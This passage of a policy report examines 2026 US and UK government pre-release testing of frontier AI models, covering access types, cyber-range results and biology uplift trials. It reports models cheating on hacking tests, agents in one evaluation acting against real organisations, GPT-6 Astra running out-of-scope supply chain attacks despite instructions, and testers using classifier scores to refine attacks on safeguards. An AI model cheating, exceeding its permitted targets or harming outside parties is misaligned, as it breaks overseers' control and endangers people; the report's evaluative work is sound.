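Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony, but cancelled it hours beforehand. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something only "doomers" wanted. Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

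The version he signed twelve days later is very similar. The draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before release to trusted partners, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The other notable change BGR found is that the agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, while the draft had them consult the director of NIST directly. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the draft already included the clause against licensing.

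So the objectors won a shorter window and little else. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called the revision a minor win for the industry. He noted that the government still decides what counts as a covered model, and that people still feared the voluntary system would become compulsory. BGR's business is influencing policy, so its opinion of who won deserves some caution. Its comparison of the two windows is sound, though, because Lennett quotes the same 90-day clause from the draft.

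The cut may make less difference than it seems to. The old and new limits were both maximums, so a developer could always have offered less. One that wants to give government testers longer can presumably still do so through CAISI, since NIST's descriptions of the CAISI agreements contain no time limit. The shorter window does change what officials can ask for without seeming unreasonable. The leading developers bring out new models every few months, so a model that spent ninety days with the government might no longer be its developer's best by the time customers got it.

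### The framework of August 2026

At the end of July the agencies were close to finishing the framework. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed questions still open: exactly how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether taking part was truly voluntary.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies had met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. Altman had reportedly seen the proposal in July, so at least one developer knew roughly what was coming. Stanciuc reported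 on 4 August that officials added only that the tests were voluntary and concerned hacking ability, and that talks on next steps were under way, most of which was already clear from the order in June.

The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News last checked, and there is no sign that it had appeared by early December 2026. Until it does, the order is the best guide to what the framework contains, though it leaves the gaps that Hess described.

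Two later government documents, which are easy to mistake for the framework, don't cover how the government gets early access to models. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for dealing with AI agents that break out of their limits during training or evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists single-use infrastructure and tight control of network connections among them. A government tester running a powerful agent would do well to follow these practices. On 3 December, officials met companies that had signed the separate White House accord in September and agreed dates for its controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an external auditor and an internal safety team by the end of 2026, and a board committee and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027.

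Nobody has explained publicly how the framework and CAISI's agreements fit together. Tom's Hardware raised the question in May, when the White House was still considering a mandatory review, and the order didn't resolve it. A developer with a model that is strong in both hacking and biology might have to deal with the NSA and CAISI at the same time, under different confidentiality terms. The NSA's decision would not cover the model's biology capabilities. The two agencies can share staff and findings, because the NSA belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce.

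### What each kind of access lets a tester find out

The order does not define "access", which can range from typing in prompts and reading the answers to working with the model's internals. The best public descriptions of what government testers have received date from September 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote about their work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both companies had reason to present themselves as cooperative, but UK AISI confirmed the main point, that both had provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

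| Kind of access | Questions it lets a tester answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Query access: prompts in, answers out | How often does the model succeed at a task? What does it refuse? | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | What can the model do at its best? How harmful are its answers? | Whether the public could get the same answers |
| Safeguard scores and switches | Which layer of protection stops an attack? How close did the attack come? | Whether an outsider without the scores would find the same attack |
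| Visible reasoning and a log of each step | How did the model reach its result? Did it cheat, or notice the test? | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Model weights | Can further training bring out a hidden ability? What goes on inside the model? | How the developer's filters and monitoring perform around it |
| Developer documents | What has the developer found already? Did the training data include the test questions? | Whether the documents are accurate |

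Query access is roughly what a paying customer has. It is enough to measure success rates and compare models, provided the models attempt the task.

Testers can avoid refusals by using a model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then adapt it step by step to versions with more protection. The unprotected versions also gave them a standard for scoring harm. If a protected model gives a vague answer to a dangerous question, a tester can compare it with the unprotected model's answer to see how much the safeguards held back.

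Anthropic also gave the testers direct access to the scores of its classifiers, which are separate programs that read a conversation and estimate how likely it is to be harmful. Without the scores, an attacker learns only whether a message got through. With them, if a tester rewords a forbidden request and the system blocks both versions, but the score falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the tester knows that the rewording helped and can push further in that direction.

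This makes testers much more effective, and it also changes what their findings mean. An ordinary attacker can't see the scores, so an attack that took a government team two weeks with them might take an outsider months, or the outsider might never find it. Such a result reveals a flaw that the developer should fix, but it is poor evidence of how soon somebody else would have found it. Anthropic reported that it patched some of the flaws the testers found and restructured its safeguards in response to another, so the deeper access clearly helped with repairs.

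OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access for testing safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, switching off certain protections. This is useful when a system has several layers of protection, because a tester who sees only that the system blocked a request can't tell which layer blocked it. If one layer does nearly all the blocking, a single trick that gets past it is enough to defeat the whole system.

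OpenAI also let the institute read the reasoning of its safety monitors, the models that check conversations for misuse. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor's reasoning can show why it let a dangerous request through. OpenAI's list doesn't include access to the reasoning of the model under test, which would help answer questions about its behaviour, such as whether it recognised that it was being tested. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can leave out things that affected the answer.

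For AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, a log of every step may be even more useful. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists may record a success and miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has a copy of them can run the model without the developer. A tester with a copy could ask the model secret questions without anyone at the company seeing them, train it further to find out whether an ability that seems absent is only dormant, or study its internal workings directly. The drawback is that a stolen copy can't be recalled. Neither NIST nor the two companies mention handing over weights in their public descriptions of this work. CAISI can download the weights of DeepSeek's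 open models, so it may be able to examine Chinese systems in ways that it can't examine American ones.

Documents may be the most useful kind of access relative to the effort of providing it. Anthropic gave testers details of how its safeguards are built, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests that its policies prohibit, so that they could concentrate on likely weak points instead of "searching blindly". OpenAI supplied its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. Without such guidance, a tester may report an answer as a failure when the developer meant to allow it.

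The length of access also matters. Anthropic gave the two institutes access at various stages of development, was in daily contact with them during critical phases, and credits this continuity with uncovering the more complex flaws. OpenAI likewise describes the British testing as continuous rather than tied to a launch. Access of at most 30 days, counted back from a date the developer sets, is different, but a developer could combine it with a longer relationship through CAISI.

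The deepest access on public record has gone to private evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the firms get model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models while they are still training. The work happens inside OpenAI's own systems, so the evaluators can't necessarily take copies of the weights. No public description of CAISI's agreements mentions source code, training data or models still in training.

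## Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks

Hacking is the dangerous ability testers can measure best once they have a model with its safeguards off. A computer can check the result of a hacking task, so no expert has to grade it. For example, the task can be to find a secret string of characters hidden on the target machine, and the computer checks whether the model reported the right string. The target can be a simulated machine that the testers reset after every attempt, which makes it easy to repeat the test.

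Both advantages have limits. A program that checks the string does not check how the model got it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported UK AISI's finding that every model it tested on hacking tried to cheat at least some of the time, meaning that it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, tried in 12.6% of tests. Testers therefore need to look through the logs before they count a success. Simulations also don't always contain the model. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations.

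### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

The simplest tests are short security puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges. The model must exploit a weakness in a small program or server to read a secret string, the "flag". A puzzle usually tests one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI grades its puzzles at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. Puzzles cost little to run, so testers can run many of them and estimate success rates fairly precisely.

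Hacking puzzles leave out most of what makes an attack hard. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised them as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. The puzzle format also reveals that there is a flaw to find, which an attacker facing a real server can't assume.

A second kind of test uses real software. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 flaws that became known after 2023 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each task gives the model a flaw to turn into a working attack. The score depends on how far the model gets through a series of steps: reaching the faulty code, making it crash, reading and writing memory at will, taking over the program's flow, and finally running code of its own choosing. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi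 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable models completed the final step on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

ExploitBench tells the model what the flaw is, so it does not test whether the model can find one. It also stops before the attacker moves through a network. The flaws are public, so a model may have read about them or their repairs in training. Having a model search for unknown flaws avoids these problems. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could build a complete attack on a browser, escaping the sandbox meant to confine web pages and running commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity partly on this evidence. These findings come from the developer rather than a government. A company has little reason to exaggerate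 results that oblige it to add safeguards, although it might do so to impress customers.

When a model is tested on finding unknown flaws in software, testers can count the ones it found but can't work out what share it missed, because nobody knows how many flaws a program such as a browser contains. Outsiders also often have to wait to check the findings, because publishing the details before the maker has repaired the software would help attackers.

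The third kind of test is a full attack on a cyber range. The model has to find its way through a simulated network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and keep track of what it has learned. This demands far more reliability than a puzzle. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 96% of the time and can't retry, it would finish about 27% of its attempts (0.96^32). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. Models can retry failed steps on a range, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it helps explain how a modest gain in skill can produce a big jump in completed attacks.

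Ranges are still easier than most real targets in some respects. They usually have no staff watching for intruders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Many also start with the attacker already inside the network, which skips the hardest step for an outsider.

### UK AISI's results in spring 2026

UK AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, roughly a word or part of a word each.)

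In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the attempt provided almost no evidence about its skill with it.

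UK AISI concluded that Mythos was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. The test range had no active defenders or defensive tools, so the institute couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. It also noted that Mythos was still improving with more computing when it reached the 100-million-token cap, so a higher cap would probably have produced better results. The easy target makes the test overstate the danger, the token cap has the opposite effect, and there is no formula for combining the two.

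The figures changed within weeks. UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported these results in May and noted that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do. A review that tests only an early checkpoint may therefore miss some capabilities of the model the developer releases.

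In the same post, UK AISI used its short, self-contained tasks to estimate a trend. It assigns each task the time that a human expert would need, based on timing people for over a third of the tasks and on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses each model's results to calculate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year.

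Mythos and GPT-5.5 beat both trends, but the tasks were too easy to measure by how much. Only six tasks took a human eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos solved all six every time, even though UK AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with those of older models. Without that limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time. The results are therefore good evidence that the models were improving quickly, but only weak evidence of how good the best ones had become.

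In September, UK AISI reported on whether GPT-6 Astra would attack unauthorised targets. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, the model completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Every target was simulated. The result is mainly about behaviour, but completing such an attack is also evidence of ability.

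### A range without a planted route

The Last Ones contains an attack path that its builders deliberately placed there. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with no deliberately placed path. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two models had solved it.

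Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. The defences include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login details. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the chief administrator account in the research part.

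GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

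The test has many caveats. UK AISI disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

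The most serious problem was an error in the router's configuration, which let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. UK AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but this error let them reach protected internal services without doing so. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do once they have a foothold in the network, but much weaker evidence about whether they could get one. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions, outside the network and inside it, separately in the next version.

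Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* noted that the simulated network may have been better protected than many live ones. A simulated network can be easier to break into than a bank's and harder than a small manufacturer's, so the same result can imply less risk for the bank than for the manufacturer.

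The public got these findings only after the models were released. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and UK AISI published its findings two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra had been available to some customers since September.

### How much ten attempts can show

Most of these results rest on only about ten attempts. If a model finishes 3 of 10, its true success rate (the share it would finish over a very long series of attempts) could be well below or above 30%. The 95% exact interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to about 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the attempts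 are independent and made under the same conditions.

| Model | Range | Attempts finished | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
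| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The newer checkpoint of Mythos finished six attempts at The Last Ones and the first checkpoint finished three, out of 20 attempts in total. This difference could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (exact test, p ≈ 0.37).

The Cooling Tower results also leave open whether the newer checkpoint improved on the first. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts there and failed them all, comparing 0 of 10 with 3 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.21. The results on both ranges suggest improvement, and UK AISI judged the newer checkpoint to be stronger, but the completed attempts alone are weak evidence of improvement.

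The same caution applies to comparisons between companies' models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described how some sceptics were arguing in June 2026 that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos, since GPT-5.5 matched it on several hacking benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished as many attempts as the first Mythos checkpoint and half as many as the newer one. The second comparison has the same p-value of 0.37, so neither the sceptics nor Anthropic can use the test to prove whether the models were equal.

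Testers would need between 40 and 50 attempts per model to tell a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence. Ninety attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost about $20,000 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. That is a small sum for a government, so the more likely obstacles are time and the staff needed to read the logs. Counting completed steps, as UK AISI does, gives testers more information from the same attempts, because an attack that fails at step 31 scores higher than one that fails at step 2. But steps differ in difficulty, so an average of 22 steps doesn't mean a model has done two-thirds of the work.

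Some conclusions hold even with so few attempts. Mythos can finish The Last Ones, and even if its true success rate is only 7%, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about half the time. The gap on Zero Energy is also unlikely to be luck. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol made only three attempts, two equally good models would produce 12 successes for one and three failures for the other just once in 455 times.

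### What CAISI has published

The American and British institutes published two joint pre-deployment evaluations in late 2024, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of o1 on 18 December. Each covered a named American model, so outsiders could connect the governments' findings to a product they could use. Models were much weaker then. UK AISI wrote in April 2026 that two years earlier the best ones could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

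CAISI has kept testing American models for hacking ability, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) confirms, but most of the hacking results it has published since then are about Chinese models. NIST released a CAISI evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 that covered cybersecurity, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. The Kimi K3 assessment includes American models mainly for comparison. The most capable of them completed 28.5 steps of The Last Ones on average, and the best two, which the assessment doesn't name in its text, finished 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. CAISI does not appear to have published another report like the one on o1, which covered a single American model before its release.

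In July 2025, CAISI's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The work is public because OpenAI described it. The staff found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Because the AI system was the target rather than the attacker, the result doesn't show how well OpenAI's models can hack, but it does show that CAISI's staff can find flaws a developer has missed.

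### What a classified benchmark adds and what it costs

The NSA's classified benchmark, which is used to decide whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, could improve on all of these tests. Unlike ExploitBench, which uses publicly known flaws, a secret benchmark can use flaws that no model has seen in training, and the NSA is one of the few organisations likely to know some. Government testers can also imitate the networks they most need to protect, including details of their defences that no agency would publish. They can compare a model's work with that of the government's own hackers, whereas public results can't show whether a model that solves puzzles at an expert level is far behind a professional team or ahead of it. Nobody outside the programme knows how much of this the NSA's benchmark does.

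When a test is classified, outsiders can't check it for mistakes. The router error in Zero Energy is publicly known because UK AISI described it, so anyone can discount the result accordingly. If a classified test had a similar error, a model might cross or fall short of the threshold for reasons unrelated to its ability, and only people with clearance could notice.

Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell how close the result was. Suppose a benchmark counts a model as covered if it succeeds in at least 5 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would be counted as covered about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time. A score of 5 of 10 should therefore be treated as a close call, but a reader told only that the model is "covered" can't distinguish it from 10 of 10 and wouldn't know to ask whether a larger token budget would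 have changed the verdict.

Much of this loss is avoidable. UK AISI and CAISI used private as well as public benchmarks in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and still published results, budgets and caveats. The NSA could release the number of attempts, the token limit and the success rate without revealing any tasks. It would give up a little secrecy, since a developer that knew its model's exact score would have a better idea of how close the model was to the threshold.

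## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons, and testing safeguards

Testers can have a model attack a simulated network, but it would be too dangerous to have it help someone make a working biological or chemical weapon. Instead, they use safer tasks that resemble parts of the process, from written questions to weeks of practical laboratory work. The more realistic tasks are more informative, but they take longer and are harder to repeat for each new model.

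Most of the public evidence concerns biology. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers chemical risk in about one page and biological risk in about nine.

### From written questions to laboratory work

Written questions are the quickest test, and once they exist, testers can put them to a new model at little cost. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting failed experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

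A low score on such a test is more useful to a reviewer than a high one. If a model can't answer experts' questions, it probably can't guide a beginner through work that experts find difficult. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) wrote that companies used this reasoning to help rule out risks. The reasoning stopped working in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't show whether a beginner could use the model's knowledge, because a beginner may ask the wrong question or miss a wrong answer.

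Planning tasks are closer to real laboratory work. The model, or a person using it, writes a plan for an experiment, and specialists judge whether it would work. This takes longer because a plan can look sound but fail on one small detail, so the specialists have to read every plan closely. According to Hindustan Times, UK AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

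To measure uplift, testers also need human participants, including a control group that works without the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of on-screen tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices got only part of the available help.

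All of this testing happens on a screen, where nobody can contaminate a dish of cells or misread a measurement. Researchers have to test people doing the physical work to find out whether the advantage holds in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind so far. Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

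The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked with a virus not known to cause disease, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

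The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Each P value in the table is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if the models made no difference.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
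| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, but nine successes are too few to establish much. The 95% interval for the ratio of its completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, models would raise a beginner's chance of finishing from 6.6% to about 17%, which would matter a good deal if the task were dangerous.

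Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Those surveyed also overestimated completion rates, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

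The researchers pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. The estimated uplift on a typical task was 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, meaning no effect, but the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. A larger share of participants with AI models also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

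Mid-2025 models probably gave beginners a modest advantage in the laboratory, but an advantage as large as the one Zhang and colleagues measured in on-screen tasks is unlikely. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone making a weapon would also have to do.

### Was the obstacle skill or bad advice?

How far the result applies to later models depends on why the participants failed. A better chatbot might not help much if they lacked practical skill, but the next generation of models could fix the problem if the cause was bad advice.

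There is evidence for both. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Many also didn't use everything the models offered, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found stronger evidence of bad advice in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. Models should be good at this step because it happens entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right pieces and 12 finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.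 But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 12 of 29 (41%) instead of 12 of 56 (21%).

The 41% is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. The correction still matters for anyone using the trial to review a newer model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly written prompts better. This is evidence that the advice has improved, but nobody yet knows how much more the participants would have achieved with it.

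Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Their argument is expert opinion based on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a test. One result of the trial supports them, since more than half of the participants without models grew cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But making a weapon would require completing a whole sequence of steps, and few of these participants completed the full sequence in the trial.

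As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial using 2026 models. The best public measurement of what people can do with AI in a laboratory is therefore more than a year old and covers models that developers have since replaced several times.

### Why a review cannot wait for a trial

The practical part of the trial alone took eight weeks, and the results came out almost six months after the last session. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

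Money is a smaller obstacle to such trials than one might expect. This one cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions ($2.9 million). However, testers can put the same questions to every new model, while each new trial needs new beginners and weeks of laboratory time. But most new question sets soon stop helping to rule out danger, because models now overtake experts on them within months.

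METR proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every model. Reviewers would use the quick tests to decide on a release, and the trials would show how well the quick tests predict what people can do in practice. If the next trial showed a large uplift, developers could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. They could do this only for models they run on their own servers, because they can't add safeguards to copies of the weights that other people have downloaded.

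The proposal seems sound to that extent, and governments could afford it. In October 2026, Britain announced extra funding for UK AISI that would pay for dozens of such trials. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) puts the sum at 120 million euros, though Reid probably meant pounds. In the same announcement, Britain created a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab is meant to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments, so it isn't clear that the lab would test models before release.

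For now, developers apply safeguards without conclusive evidence that their models can help someone build these weapons. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it treated the product as high risk for biological misuse. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, said that it had no definitive evidence that the model could guide a novice to severe biological harm but had activated safeguards anyway, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic does much the same with a threshold it calls CB-1, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed this threshold, and that it treats Claude Opus 5 as though it had. The company also wrote that deciding exactly whether a model has crossed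 a threshold matters less once the right safeguards are in place. That is reasonable, but it makes the company's case for release depend heavily on the safeguards.

Precaution is harder to apply to novel weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. A trial with undergraduates provides almost no evidence on that, and one with experts would be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and it is unclear what counts as success in new research.

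### What government testers add

A company can hire biologists, but it normally can't check a model's answers against classified information. If a model explains in detail how part of a nuclear weapon works, it may take a government tester with the right clearance to tell whether the explanation reveals a real secret or is a plausible mistake. The government's advantage is probably smaller in biology, where far more of the relevant knowledge is published, but cleared specialists may still know which steps have delayed real weapons programmes.

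The best-documented example concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, and with the department's national laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

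Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic announced the tool in August 2025, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) noted, about 16 months after the work began.

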